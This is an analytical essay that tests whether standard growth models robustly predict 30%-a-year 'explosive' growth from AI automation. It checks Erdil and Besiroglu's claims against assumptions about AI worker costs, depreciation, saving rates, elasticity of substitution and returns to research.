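# Do growth models robustly predict explosive growth from AI? Returns to scale, investment delays and parameter values

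## Growth models, returns to scale and what counts as explosive growth

A growth model is a set of equations that links an economy's output to its inputs, chiefly workers, machines and technology, and describes how those inputs change over time. Economists use such models to explain why growth in rich countries has been steady for more than a century and what might change it. More recently, some economists and AI researchers have used them to study full automation, in which AI and robots can do every task that human workers do.

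Some of them conclude that world growth could then rise about tenfold, to 30% a year or more. Growth this fast is usually called explosive. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research organisation Epoch AI make an unusually broad version of the claim. They argue that standard growth models, given realistic numbers, yield explosive growth under quite different assumptions. Checking this requires some growth theory, but most of it is no harder than exponents.

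### Workers, machines and diminishing returns

At the centre of a growth model stands a production function, the formula that turns inputs into output. A common one is

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Y is output, L is labour and K is capital, such as machines, buildings and computers. A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, which economists usually interpret as technology. The exponents mean that one per cent more labour raises output by about 0.7%, and one per cent more capital by about 0.3%. In competitive markets, they also equal the shares of income that go to workers and to the owners of capital.

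In an example economy, one unit of labour and one unit of capital produce an output of 100 (own arithmetic throughout the example). Adding a second unit of capital, with the same workers, raises output to 123. A third raises it to 139 and a fourth to about 152, so the gains shrink from 23 to 16 to 13. Ten units of capital do not quite double the original output. Capital has diminishing returns here because the workers are already busy with the machines they have.

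Diminishing returns also limit how much growth saving can produce. Suppose output starts at 100 a year and the machines are worth 300. People save and invest 20% of output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. Investment is 20 in the first year and wear is 15, so the stock of machines grows. But wear rises in proportion to the stock, while output, and therefore investment, rises more slowly. Wear catches up with investment when output reaches 113, and growth stops. If people save 40% instead, output stops growing at 152.

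Doubling the saving rate thus makes this economy 35% richer but leaves its long-run growth rate at zero. Economists call such a one-off rise a level effect. A growth effect changes the growth rate permanently, or at least for a long time. Lasting growth in this model has to come from more workers or better technology, and investment can't increase either of them.

### When output can buy workers

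An input is accumulable if people can increase its stock by investing output, as they can with machines. Human labour is not accumulable, because a richer country can use its output to train workers better but not to produce many more of them. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a plain-language summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, describes labour as probably the only key input that an economy cannot readily scale up as it grows.

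AI workers would change that. If an AI system can do a person's job, then the labour force grows with spending, and Erdil and Besiroglu write its growth as

dL/dt = s × f × Y / c − δ × L

Here s is the share of output that is saved, f is the share of those savings spent on AI workers, c is the cost of one AI worker who replaces one person, and δ is the rate at which AI workers wear out. In a model with only human workers, the left-hand side would depend on births, deaths and migration. With AI workers, it depends on Y, because some output is invested in more workers, who then produce more output.

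If both inputs in the earlier example double, output rises from 100 to 200 and investment doubles too, so the next doubling of both inputs is as easy to fund as the last. Diminishing returns no longer stop growth, because capital never outgrows the labour that works with it. Economists call this an AK model. Output is proportional to accumulable capital, including AI workers, so the growth rate equals the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus the depreciation rate.

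That formula gives lasting growth, but not necessarily fast growth. If each dollar of machines and AI workers produces 33 cents of output a year, people save 20% and depreciation is 5%, the economy grows at 1.7% a year for ever. To grow at 30% with the same saving and depreciation, each dollar would have to produce $1.75 a year (own arithmetic). Growth therefore depends heavily on c, because cheap AI workers mean more output per dollar invested.

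### Returns to scale

Returns to scale describe how output changes when all inputs double. In the formula above, the exponents add up to one, so output exactly doubles, which economists call constant returns. The usual defence of this assumption is that replicating a factory, including its staff, should double output.

Returns fall short of this when an input cannot be copied. If land has a weight of 0.1 in production and its supply is fixed, doubling everything else multiplies output by only 1.87. Increasing returns, where output more than doubles, come mainly from ideas. The second factory needs its own machines and workers, but it does not need to invent the product again. An economy that doubles its workers and machines while improving its technology through research more than doubles its output.

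Erdil and Besiroglu derive in an appendix how returns to scale govern the growth rate. Suppose that doubling every input that investment can expand, including technology, multiplies output by 2^h.

1. Investment is a fixed share of output, so the stock of inputs, X, grows at a rate proportional to Y/X.
2. Output is proportional to X^h, which makes X proportional to Y^(1/h).
3. The growth rate is therefore proportional to Y^(1 − 1/h).

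When h equals 1, the exponent is zero and the economy grows at the same rate whatever its size. When h is above 1, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and when h is below 1, growth slows. All three cases include AI workers, so making labour accumulable does not determine which one applies.

The value of h depends on two numbers. The returns to accumulable inputs, d, are the percentage rise in output from a 1% increase in every accumulable input, with technology held fixed. The returns to research, r, are the long-run percentage rise in productivity from a 1% rise in research effort. Research effort matters most in semi-endogenous growth theory, which holds that research raises productivity but that each further gain takes more research than the last. Lasting growth then requires research effort to keep growing. Today that requires a growing number of people, a limit that AI researchers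 would also remove.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input or task can replace another. The production function above has a σ of 1. When σ is below 1, inputs are complements and the scarce one limits output, as a shortage of drivers limits a haulage firm however many lorries it buys. Some papers use ρ = (σ − 1)/σ instead, which is negative for complements. σ matters most while automation is partial and humans do the remaining tasks.

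### Thirty per cent a year

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which real gross world product, the world's inflation-adjusted output, exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. They mean output as it would be measured by statistical agencies at least as good as those of rich countries today. Davidson (2021) had already used the 30% threshold for the same purpose in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*

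At 30% annual growth, output doubles in about 2.6 years and grows almost fourteenfold in a decade (own arithmetic). World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, according to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund expects a similar rate of 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025. At 3.1%, output doubles in about 23 years.

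China is the usual example of very fast growth in a large economy. Erdil and Besiroglu put its sustained growth at around 10% a year, and at around 15% in its best single years. Macrotrends' *China GDP Growth Rate 1961-2024* lists 14.2% for both 1992 and 2007. Explosive growth would mean the whole world growing twice as fast as China did in its best years. China was also catching up, so it could copy foreign technology and sell to foreign markets.

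The clause about earlier peaks excludes recoveries. According to Statistics Times' *GDP Growth of China* (2026), Chinese output fell by 27.3% in 1961 and by another 5.6% in 1962, then grew by 10.3% in 1963 and 18.2% in 1964. The 1964 rate is higher than any quoted above for the reform era's boom years, yet output that year was still about a tenth below its 1960 level (own arithmetic). A world rebuilding after a catastrophe could similarly grow by 30% a year for a year or two, and that growth should not be counted as an effect of AI.

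### Hyperbolic growth is something else

Growth is hyperbolic when its rate rises with output fast enough that the equations reach infinity at a finite date, which happens when h is above 1. No real economy reaches infinity, so the model must have broken down by that date. Some economists use "explosive" for this property. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), for instance, applies the word to a model economy whose output becomes unbounded in finite time, with no threshold for the growth rate. A calculation with the rule from the previous section, starting from 3% growth and ignoring depreciation, shows how much the two meanings differ (own arithmetic).

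| h | Output when all accumulable inputs double | Growth rate over time | Years until growth reaches 30% | Size of the economy by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.87 times | falls | never | – |
| 1 | 2 times | stays at 3% | never | – |
| 1.1 | 2.14 times | rises | about 330 | tens of billions of times today's |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | rises | about 90 | about 700 times |
| 2 | 4 times | rises | about 60 | about 80 times |

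When h is 1.1, growth is hyperbolic from the start but would take more than three centuries to become explosive. The economy would reach the planet's physical limits long before then. Proving that a model has increasing returns therefore doesn't show that it would produce 30% growth soon enough to matter.

The starting rate matters as much as h. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which labour and capital are perfect substitutes once automation is complete, and growth is then steady at 18% a year. At that rate, the economy doubles in just over four years, but growth is still below the 30% threshold. With h at 1.1, starting from 18% shortens the wait for explosive growth from 330 years to about 25 (own arithmetic).

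Explosive growth can also occur without hyperbolic growth. An AK economy with cheap enough AI workers might grow at a constant 35% a year. Even a level effect can produce explosive growth if it happens fast enough. A one-off tenfold rise in output at an even pace exceeds 30% a year only if it takes less than about nine years (own arithmetic). Erdil and Besiroglu give an example of a much larger rise that is too slow, in which output grows ten-thousandfold over 80 years, or roughly 12% a year.

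### The claim under test

Erdil and Besiroglu published their paper in 2023 and revised it in July 2024. In the first version, they write that growth models "often predict explosive growth by default" when AI can replace human labour on most or all tasks. They changed "often" to "consistently" in the revision. In both versions, they describe the prediction as robust to whether returns to scale are constant or increasing and to whether investment takes time to become productive. The discussion in the revision also includes decreasing returns.

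Replacing "often" with "consistently" makes the claim much harder to defend, because even a few models that give growth of 10% or 18% would then contradict it, unless those models contain something unrealistic.

Both versions require parameter values to be realistic, and much depends on that condition. Erdil and Besiroglu concede elsewhere in the paper that the prediction holds for almost any parameters in some models, including those with increasing returns, but is sensitive to them in others. For constant returns they claim only that "a substantial fraction of plausible parameter values" leads to explosive growth, and by their own estimate a tenfold rise in the computing power that an AI worker needs makes it unlikely at the hardware prices they used. The constant-returns models therefore don't predict explosive growth consistently. A fair test has to take its parameter values from evidence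 about costs, saving and research, rather than picking values that give 30% growth and then calling them realistic.

The claim about models is separate from a forecast. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not (33% to 66% on their scale) if AI that can do most or all human work arrives this century. Regulation, or a shortage of some input the equations leave out, could hold growth down even if every model in the paper were correct given its assumptions.

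The narrower questions for each model are whether growth accelerates at all once AI can replace human labour, whether it then passes 30% a year with parameter values we can defend on independent grounds, and how many years that takes.

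## Constant returns: AI workers as a form of capital

The constant-returns version of the model is a hard test of Erdil and Besiroglu's claim because technology is fixed, so the economy can grow only by building more machines and AI workers. Whether growth reaches 30% a year depends mostly on the price of an AI worker, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

### Deriving the growth rate

The model has a production function and an investment equation for each kind of capital:

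Y = A × L^α × K^(1 − α)

dL/dt = s × f × Y / c − δ × L

dK/dt = s × (1 − f) × Y − δ × K

As before, s is the saving rate, f is the share of savings spent on AI workers, c is the price of an AI worker, and δ is the depreciation rate. The growth rate follows in five steps.

1. Let W be the value of all AI workers and machines together, so W = c × L + K. Human workers soon become a negligible part of L.
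2. AI workers receive a fraction f of investment, so in the long run they make up a fraction f of W. The economy has f × W / c AI workers and (1 − f) × W of machines.
3. Put into the production function, this gives Y = A × c^(−α) × f^α × (1 − f)^(1 − α) × W. Output is proportional to W.
4. W grows by s × Y − δ × W a year. Dividing by W gives the growth rate.
5. Growth is fastest when f equals α.

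The result is

g = A × s × c^(−α) × α^α × (1 − α)^(1 − α) − δ

Erdil and Besiroglu derive a longer expression in an appendix, which simplifies to this one. Output does not appear on the right-hand side, so growth is constant, as in any AK model. Before depreciation, doubling the saving rate doubles growth. If α is 0.7, a tenfold rise in c divides growth by five.

### A worker for $15,000

Erdil and Besiroglu set A to about 2,337 so that the production function reproduces the American economy of 2019, when about 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced $20 trillion of output. The calibration uses American data, although their definition of explosive growth concerns world output.

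They estimate c from the computing power of the human brain. Computing power is usually measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a chip, and they assume that the brain performs about 10^15 of these per second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. At the hardware prices they used, a dollar bought about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, so matching a brain cost $15,000. With 20% of output saved and no depreciation, growth is

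2,337 × 0.2 × 15,000^(−0.7) × 0.54 ≈ 0.30

In this economy, each dollar of AI workers and machines produces $1.51 of output a year, compared with 29 cents for each dollar of American capital in 2019 (own arithmetic).

The base case only just gives explosive growth. At a saving rate of 20%, the formula requires c to be below about $15,060 for this to happen. The true limit is slightly higher, because the equations compound continuously, so a rate of 26% in them amounts to 30% over a full year.

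The brain estimate comes from a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts. In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he writes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. The requirement could still be much higher, though he puts the chance that it exceeds 10^21 FLOP per second at under 10%.

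At 10^16, c is $150,000 and growth is 6%. Much smaller changes matter too. Erdil and Besiroglu round the brain's yearly computation up to 10^23 FLOP in their discussion of physical limits. The rounding is harmless there, but here it would raise c to $50,000 and cut growth to 13% (own arithmetic).

They also give reasons to expect a lower c. Developers can copy their best AI system as often as they like and spread the cost of training it over all the copies. Software may also become more efficient than the brain.

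### A yearly bill or a purchase price?

Erdil and Besiroglu describe c as the cost of building an AI worker in the main text and as the cost of running one in the appendix. In the investment equation, c has to be the cost of building one, because every c dollars invested adds one worker that lasts until it wears out.

Their $15,000 pays for one year of an AI worker's computing. A footnote bases the figure on Nvidia's H100 chip, which cost about $30,000, and assumes that it runs for three years at 40% of its top speed and uses $30,000 of energy. They give the result as 2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar per year. But the chip performs about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP over the three years, and dividing that by the total cost of $60,000 gives 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, with no "per year" in the unit (own arithmetic). An AI worker that lasts three years therefore costs about $45,000 to buy, and about a third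 of the stock wears out each year, although the base case treats depreciation as negligible.

They do consider faster depreciation in another footnote. They note that if everything depreciates at 30% a year, doubling the saving rate to 40% is enough to restore explosive growth, and East Asian countries have saved that much. But that calculation keeps c at $15,000. With c at $45,000, 30% growth would require a saving rate of about 86% (own arithmetic).

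Treating c as rent doesn't solve the problem, because someone would first have to invest in the chips. With the machines they had in 2019, American firms would want to rent about 43 billion AI workers at $15,000 a year (own arithmetic).

Other corrections favour Erdil and Besiroglu. Their c is the price of a brain's worth of computing for every hour of the year, but a full-time employee works only about 2,000 of those 8,760 hours. An AI worker that runs continuously therefore does the work of 4.4 employees, which lowers the purchase price per employee replaced from $45,000 to about $10,300.

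Computing has probably also become cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving time of about 2.5 years for hardware prices. If that trend held from 2023, the $10,300 would fall to about $4,500 in 2026. This is an extrapolation, not a market price, and their calculation leaves out the possibility that a rush to build AI workers could drive up chip prices.

Robots could undo much of this gain. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an industrial spot-welding robot costs about $100,000. They leave robots out of c because they expect robot prices to fall by an amount that is hard to predict. If one AI worker in three needs such a robot, and the robots also work around the clock, c rises from $4,500 to about $12,100.

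The table shows long-run growth in each case (own calculations). When AI workers and machines wear out at different rates, δ_L and δ_K, the growth rate g satisfies (g + δ_L)^α × (g + δ_K)^(1 − α) = A × s × c^(−α) × α^α × (1 − α)^(1 − α).

| Case | c | Saving rate | Yearly depreciation | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $15,000 | 20% | none | 30% |
| Brain needs 10^16 FLOP per second | $150,000 | 20% | none | 6% |
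| Fast depreciation | $15,000 | 20% | 30% | about 0% |
| Fast depreciation, high saving | $15,000 | 40% | 30% | 31% |
| Purchase price for three years | $45,000 | 20% | AI workers 33%, machines 5% | none, only a level effect |
| The same, working around the clock | $10,300 | 20% | AI workers 33%, machines 5% | 17% |
| The same, at extrapolated 2026 prices | $4,500 | 20% | AI workers 33%, machines 5% | 47% |
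| The same, with a robot for every third worker | $12,100 | 20% | AI workers 33%, machines 5% | 13% |

In the $45,000 case, saving 20% of what AI workers and machines produce is not enough to replace them. Output still rises at first because human workers' output also helps to pay for them, but it eventually levels off.

None of the last four rows uses an implausible value, but their results range from no lasting growth to 47%. Erdil and Besiroglu's claim of a "substantial fraction" of plausible values under constant returns is fair, though they add that they do not strongly endorse the calculation.

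### Too few machines per worker

The production function also lets AI workers be productive with very little equipment. An American worker in 2019 had about $390,000 of capital to work with. In the base case, each AI worker has $6,400 (own arithmetic). A construction crew with a sixtieth of its usual equipment would struggle, but the function's elasticity of substitution of 1 makes extra labour a good replacement for missing machines.

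That is a generous assumption. In another part of their paper, Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States. A production function with a lower elasticity can be fitted to the same 2019 economy:

Y = 20 × [0.7 × (L/180)^ρ + 0.3 × (K/70)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here output and capital are in trillions of dollars and workers in millions. With the other base-case values unchanged, growth falls from 30% to 24% at an elasticity of 0.87, 17% at 0.7 and 10% at 0.45 (own arithmetic). At an elasticity of 0.5 and a 20% saving rate, growth could not exceed 19% even if AI workers were free, because the supply of machines would limit output. Saving more would still raise growth, since the economy could build more machines.

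These estimates come from economies whose mix of labour and machines is close to today's. Given enough time, firms might redesign production around very cheap labour, which could raise the elasticity. But the range that Erdil and Besiroglu cite is enough to push their own base case below 30%.

### Faster growth without explosive growth

The case for some acceleration is much stronger. Trammell and Korinek review the economic literature on full automation in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), which was published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. In their 2025 revision, they conclude that automating production alone would robustly and dramatically raise the growth rate, even if humans still did the research.

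In the simplest case, output equals A × K + B × L, where L is human labour and K includes robots that can do any job. A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Because machines build more machines, output grows exponentially even without technical progress. This result holds even when substitution is far from perfect, as long as the elasticity of substitution between capital and human labour stays above 1.

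Trammell and Korinek make an exception for economies where people save almost nothing or where A is so low that machines replicate slowly. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, an expensive AI worker has the same effect as a low A. The review's "robustly" therefore applies to the claim that growth accelerates, and the review does not claim that growth passes 30%.

Firms could start to replace people in every job long before AI workers were cheap enough for explosive growth. With the 2019 figures, one more worker added about $78,000 a year to American output, and one more dollar of machines added 8.6 cents. An AI worker who never wore out would therefore have been a better investment than machines at any price below about $900,000. With a three-year life, the limit is about $210,000. Yet even without depreciation, an economy of AI workers who cost $900,000 each would grow at only 1.7% a year (own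 arithmetic).

Trammell and Korinek show that rising wages alone could bring this about. If machines that can do all work can be built at some price, wages that keep rising will eventually make them worth building.

Growth could also be faster at first than in the long run, because the economy would start with plenty of machines and few AI workers. Spending 20% of American output in 2019, or $4 trillion, on AI workers at $15,000 each would have bought 267 million in a year, more than the whole workforce, and raised output by almost 90%. If each AI worker cost $45,000 and lasted three years, output would grow by about 30% in the first year, 19% in the second and 13% in the third (own arithmetic). This would be a level effect, though it might briefly count as explosive growth.

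Limited chip production makes even such a burst hard to achieve. Trammell and Korinek calculate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if the software were as efficient as the brain. That capacity has doubled roughly every ten months for six years. At that rate, it would match the 2019 American workforce in about three and a half years (own arithmetic). But information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of American output, while in the base case 14% of output goes to AI workers alone.

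### When computers keep getting cheaper

A constant c is a cautious assumption if hardware prices continue to fall. If prices halved every 2.5 years, growth before depreciation would rise by about a fifth each year. An economy whose growth began at 6%, because its AI workers needed 10^16 FLOP per second, would reach 30% after about eight years (own arithmetic). Technical progress would then drive the acceleration, although it enters the model as a lower price rather than a higher A.

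Falling computer prices are central to an older model, from Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). Hanson deliberately chooses assumptions that make rapid growth difficult. In his model, doubling all inputs less than doubles output, which rules out hyperbolic growth. He gives labour an exponent of 0.25, ordinary computers 0.02 and all other capital, including education, 0.5. The human population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%, while computer prices halve every two years.

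Before machines can do human work, this economy grows at 4.3% a year. Afterwards, the whole weight of labour moves to computers, and growth becomes

g = (0.01 + 0.27 × p) / (1 − 0.77)

where p is the rate at which computer prices fall, about 0.35 a year. That gives 45%, a doubling of output every 18 months. Erdil and Besiroglu quote the figure as 40%.

If computer prices stopped falling, p would be zero and growth would be 4.3%, the same as before machine intelligence. For 30% growth, prices would have to halve at least once every 3.2 years (own arithmetic). In Hanson's model, long-run growth depends on how fast AI workers get cheaper, not on their initial price. In Erdil and Besiroglu's constant-returns model, growth depends on the price itself, which doesn't need to keep falling.

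Hanson also tests what happens if customers insist on people for some jobs, such as waiting tables. When human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, output grows about 31% a year, doubling every 27 months. However, his model ignores depreciation and assumes that investors can produce any amount of capital instantly, both of which raise growth.

### How much people would save

Erdil and Besiroglu use a saving rate of 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country. Saving rates in developed countries have been very roughly constant over the past century, according to the earlier version of Trammell and Korinek's review (2020). But savers in past economies never earned $1.51 a year for every dollar invested.

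Standard theory predicts that people would save much more at such returns. In the standard equation, consumption growth equals the interest rate minus a rate of impatience, all divided by η, which measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a poorer present and a richer future. With an impatience of 3% a year, base-case growth would be 148% if η is 1 and 74% if η is 2. A saving rate of 20% corresponds to an η of about 5 (own arithmetic). That saving rate is low by this standard, but Erdil and Besiroglu point out that people who expect to be rich soon might see little reason to save now.

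Saving also depends on who receives the income. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live on wages save less than those who live on capital, and full automation shifts income towards the owners of capital. If workers save 10% of their income and owners save 40%, national saving starts at 19% and approaches 40% as wages become negligible, which would double growth in the base case (own arithmetic). Saving could fall instead if impatient retirees own most of the capital, as in some models that Trammell and Korinek review.

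The transition could run short of funding before then. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, model an economy in which workers' savings initially help to pay for automation. If automation cuts wages too quickly, it can reduce the savings that fund it. This danger passes once the owners of capital and AI workers save enough to finance further automation alone, which Edhan and Hellman call breakaway. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, everyone saves the same share of income, so the problem cannot arise. Edhan and Hellman's model is theoretical, and they do not estimate how likely such a shortfall is.

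### More workers or richer people?

A country that doubles its population may double its output without raising output per person. Erdil and Besiroglu raise this objection to their own model. It is also central to *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the Foundation for American Innovation's critique of their paper. The critique argues that accumulating inputs can raise total output, but that lasting growth in output per person has to come from technology and institutions.

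This is true when the additional workers are people, because they also need a share of the output. AI workers are not counted in the population, and their upkeep is part of c. With a constant human population, output per person in the base case grows at 30% a year, just like total output. But the additional income need not reach everyone. Competition from AI workers would reduce what an additional worker adds to output from $78,000 to about $23,000 a year, and it would stay there (own arithmetic). People who own no capital would become poorer even as the economy doubled every two or three years. Hanson likewise finds that consumption per person can rise rapidly if people keep a fixed fraction of all capital, even as consumption per intelligent being, including machines, falls.

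The Foundation for American Innovation also objects that constant returns are a knife-edge assumption. If returns are even slightly below constant, for example because land is fixed, growth eventually falls toward zero, but this can take a long time. If doubling all inputs multiplies output by 2^0.95, an economy that starts at 30% growth still grows at about 27% after output has risen tenfold and at 21% after it has risen a thousandfold (own arithmetic). The base case has no margin, so its growth would drop below 30% almost at once, but it would remain several times faster than today's for decades.

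A harder question is what people would do with so much output if nobody invented anything new to buy. The critique gives the example of Jay Leno, a car collector who can own far more cars than he has time to drive. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that in most countries, raising the average standard of living to that of the richest residents would increase output by orders of magnitude without any new technology. A hundredfold increase would allow about 18 years of growth at 30% a year (own arithmetic). Some of what rich people buy, such as houses in the best locations, would still be scarce, but AI workers could provide much of the personal service that only the rich can afford today.

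Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the objection has some merit. They expect explosive growth to be significantly harder to achieve if AI can do existing jobs but cannot speed up research.

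## Increasing returns: when output also pays for new ideas

An economy that can build AI workers can employ some of them as researchers. It can then spend output on improving technology, just as it spends output on machines. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this a relatively strong argument for explosive growth, because research would need only modest success for growth to keep accelerating. Their condition for acceleration does not determine when growth would reach 30% a year.

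### Why ideas create increasing returns

Economists call ideas non-rival because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* (2024), Besiroglu points out that a hundred people can use the chain rule of calculus without anyone rediscovering it, whereas giving each of them a computer means building a hundred computers. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, traces increasing returns to non-rivalry.

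When an economy doubles its workers, machines and researchers, the additional discoveries improve the old factories as well as the new ones. If these discoveries eventually raise productivity by 25%, output rises to 2.5 times its original level.

Besiroglu argues that this feedback has operated before. In farming societies, more food supported more people, who had more ideas and grew more food, so growth accelerated over the centuries. Later, families stopped having more children as they grew richer, which broke the link between output and population. AI workers would restore that link. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the data for early history are poor and that some economists regard institutions as a more fundamental cause of growth.

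### The condition for acceleration

The model has a production function and an equation for ideas:

Y = A × F(X)

(dA/dt) / A = a × A^(−φ) × I^λ

X is the stock of workers and machines, which grow in proportion to each other. Doubling X multiplies F by 2^d, where d is the returns to accumulable inputs. I is spending on research and a is a constant. The exponent φ measures how much harder research becomes as technology improves. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work.

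Productivity can grow at a constant rate only if the right-hand side of the idea equation stays constant, which requires φ times the growth rate of A to equal λ times the growth rate of I. A 1% rise in research effort therefore raises productivity by λ/φ per cent in the long run. This ratio is r, the returns to research.

Erdil and Besiroglu derive the condition for acceleration as follows.

1. Output grows at the growth rate of A plus the growth rate of F.
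2. A fixed share of output goes to research, so A grows at a rate proportional to A^(−φ) × Y^λ.
3. Another fixed share goes to workers and machines, so X grows at a rate proportional to Y/X. F equals Y/A and is proportional to X^d, which makes this rate proportional to A^(1/d) × Y^(1 − 1/d).
4. A higher A lowers the rate in step 2 and raises the rate in step 3. A weighted geometric average of the two, with a weight of 1/(1 + dφ) on the first, cancels A altogether. The sum of the two rates is at least proportional to this average.
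5. Output therefore grows at a rate at least proportional to Y^ε, where ε = (r + d − 1) / (1/φ + d).

The denominator is always positive, so growth accelerates whenever r + d is above 1. Growth can be steady if the sum is exactly 1, and it slows down if the sum is below 1. When λ is 1, ε simplifies to 1 − 1/(r + d), which is the earlier rule for returns to scale with h equal to r + d.

Erdil and Besiroglu take an r of 0.32 from research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so d only has to exceed 0.68. At that value, doubling all workers and machines with the same technology would raise output by 60% (own arithmetic), and research would supply the rest of the doubling in output. Erdil and Besiroglu call 0.68 the threshold for explosive growth, but by their own definition it is only the threshold for hyperbolic growth.

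The low threshold also depends on how technology enters the production function. Because A multiplies everything else, the stock of machines can grow much faster than technology and still be useful. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if technology and machines had to grow at the same rate, r would have to exceed 0.5 even with a d of 1, so an r of 0.32 would not be enough. They use the multiplicative form because Bloom and colleagues do.

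### How long the acceleration takes

A simple equation shows how long an economy above the threshold might take to reach 30% growth (own illustration). Let output start at 1 and grow according to

dY/dt = g₀ × Y^(1 + ε)

where g₀ is the starting growth rate. After t years, growth has risen to g₀ / (1 − ε × g₀ × t), which becomes infinite after 1/(ε × g₀) years.

With r at 0.32, d at 1 and λ at 1, ε is about 0.24. If growth starts at 3% a year, it reaches 30% after about 124 years, when the economy would be roughly ten thousand times its present size. Output becomes infinite after about 137 years. If d is 0.7, the economy still passes the test, but growth takes about 1,500 years to reach 30%.

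A starting growth rate of 3% is too low if AI workers are cheap, because building them would raise growth before any new research yields results. In the constant-returns model, growth was 6% when an AI worker cost $150,000, and 17% when AI workers cost $10,300 and lasted three years. The table uses these as starting rates (own arithmetic).

| d | ε | Years to 30% growth, starting from 3% | Starting from 6% | Starting from 17% |
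|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 124 | 55 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 166 | 74 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 280 | 124 | 24 |
| 0.7 | 0.02 | 1,530 | 680 | 130 |

Technology would at first lag behind the boom in AI workers, and the simple equation leaves this out. If growth jumps to 17% while productivity is still rising by 1% a year, and d is 1, the wait is about 13 years instead of 11 (own arithmetic).

Research therefore matters most for economies that build AI workers almost fast enough for explosive growth. An economy that grows 17% a year with fixed technology is well short of explosive growth, but with research it gets there in little more than a decade. Research helps much less when AI workers are expensive. AI workers that cost $45,000 and last three years could not produce enough to replace themselves. Productivity would have to rise by about a third before they could, which takes 30 years at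 1% a year (own arithmetic), although cheaper chips could reduce that time.

### Where the figure for r comes from

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a working paper, compares American research effort with its results, which it measures by the growth of total factor productivity in each decade. To estimate how many researchers the country could have hired, it divides national spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This spending is mostly on research and development but also includes software, books and films.

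Research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth slowed by almost half. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by a factor of 41. Bloom and colleagues estimate that φ is 3.4 if λ is 1, which makes r about 0.29. Erdil and Besiroglu's value of 0.32 comes from the version published in 2020.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of estimation methods, describes the calculation as a ratio of two growth rates. Dividing productivity growth of about 1.5% by research growth of 4.3% gives 0.35 (own arithmetic). This is a little higher than 0.29 because the shortcut treats productivity growth as steady. The two estimates give a threshold for d of between 0.65 and 0.71, so the difference hardly matters.

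The choice of industry matters much more. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an r of 0.14 to 0.27 for corn, soybeans and wheat, 0.6 to 1.1 for listed companies, and 5 for transistor density on computer chips (own arithmetic from their estimates of φ). Research productivity in chips has fallen quickly only because research effort there grew so fast. Relative to the progress made, returns have diminished less in chips than in any other case with a positive φ.

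Besiroglu argues that total factor productivity is the right measure because it averages over the kinds of research that make the economy more productive. That average could change if AI dominated the economy and more research went into software and chips. Besiroglu and his colleagues estimated r for software by studying Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Contributors submit changes, and each modified version plays against the current one. The number of tests indicates research effort, and the computing power saved by successful changes indicates progress. When the growth of effort doubles, the growth of progress increases by slightly less than a factor of two, which puts r a little below 1. Whether such gains would spread depends on how research in one sector helps the others.

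#### Why a higher r can mean a longer wait

The ratio of two trends gives λ/φ but not λ itself. *Estimating Idea Production* cites two meta-analyses by Neves and Sequeira that examine the exponents separately. They find that adding researchers has strongly diminishing returns, while a larger stock of existing ideas makes new ones only slightly harder to find.

In another appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu use these meta-analyses to set λ at 0.2. In the notation above, φ is also 0.2, so r is 1, three times Bloom and colleagues' figure. Yet ε falls to 0.17, and with a d of 1 the wait from a 3% start rises from 124 to 180 years (own arithmetic). More research eventually brings larger benefits, but they take longer to arrive because doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 15%.

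Other estimates vary even more. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists studies in which the exponent on research effort ranges from 0.10 to 0.85 and the exponent on existing ideas from 0.02 to 1.44. An exponent above 1 on existing ideas means discoveries make further progress easier, the opposite of what Bloom and colleagues find. Several of these studies count patents instead of measuring productivity, and patents vary greatly in value.

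#### Did research cause the growth?

All these calculations assume that measured research produced the measured progress. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, points out that many improvements come from production workers, engineers and customers instead of research departments. If part of the growth would have happened without the measured research, Bloom and colleagues' method overstates r.

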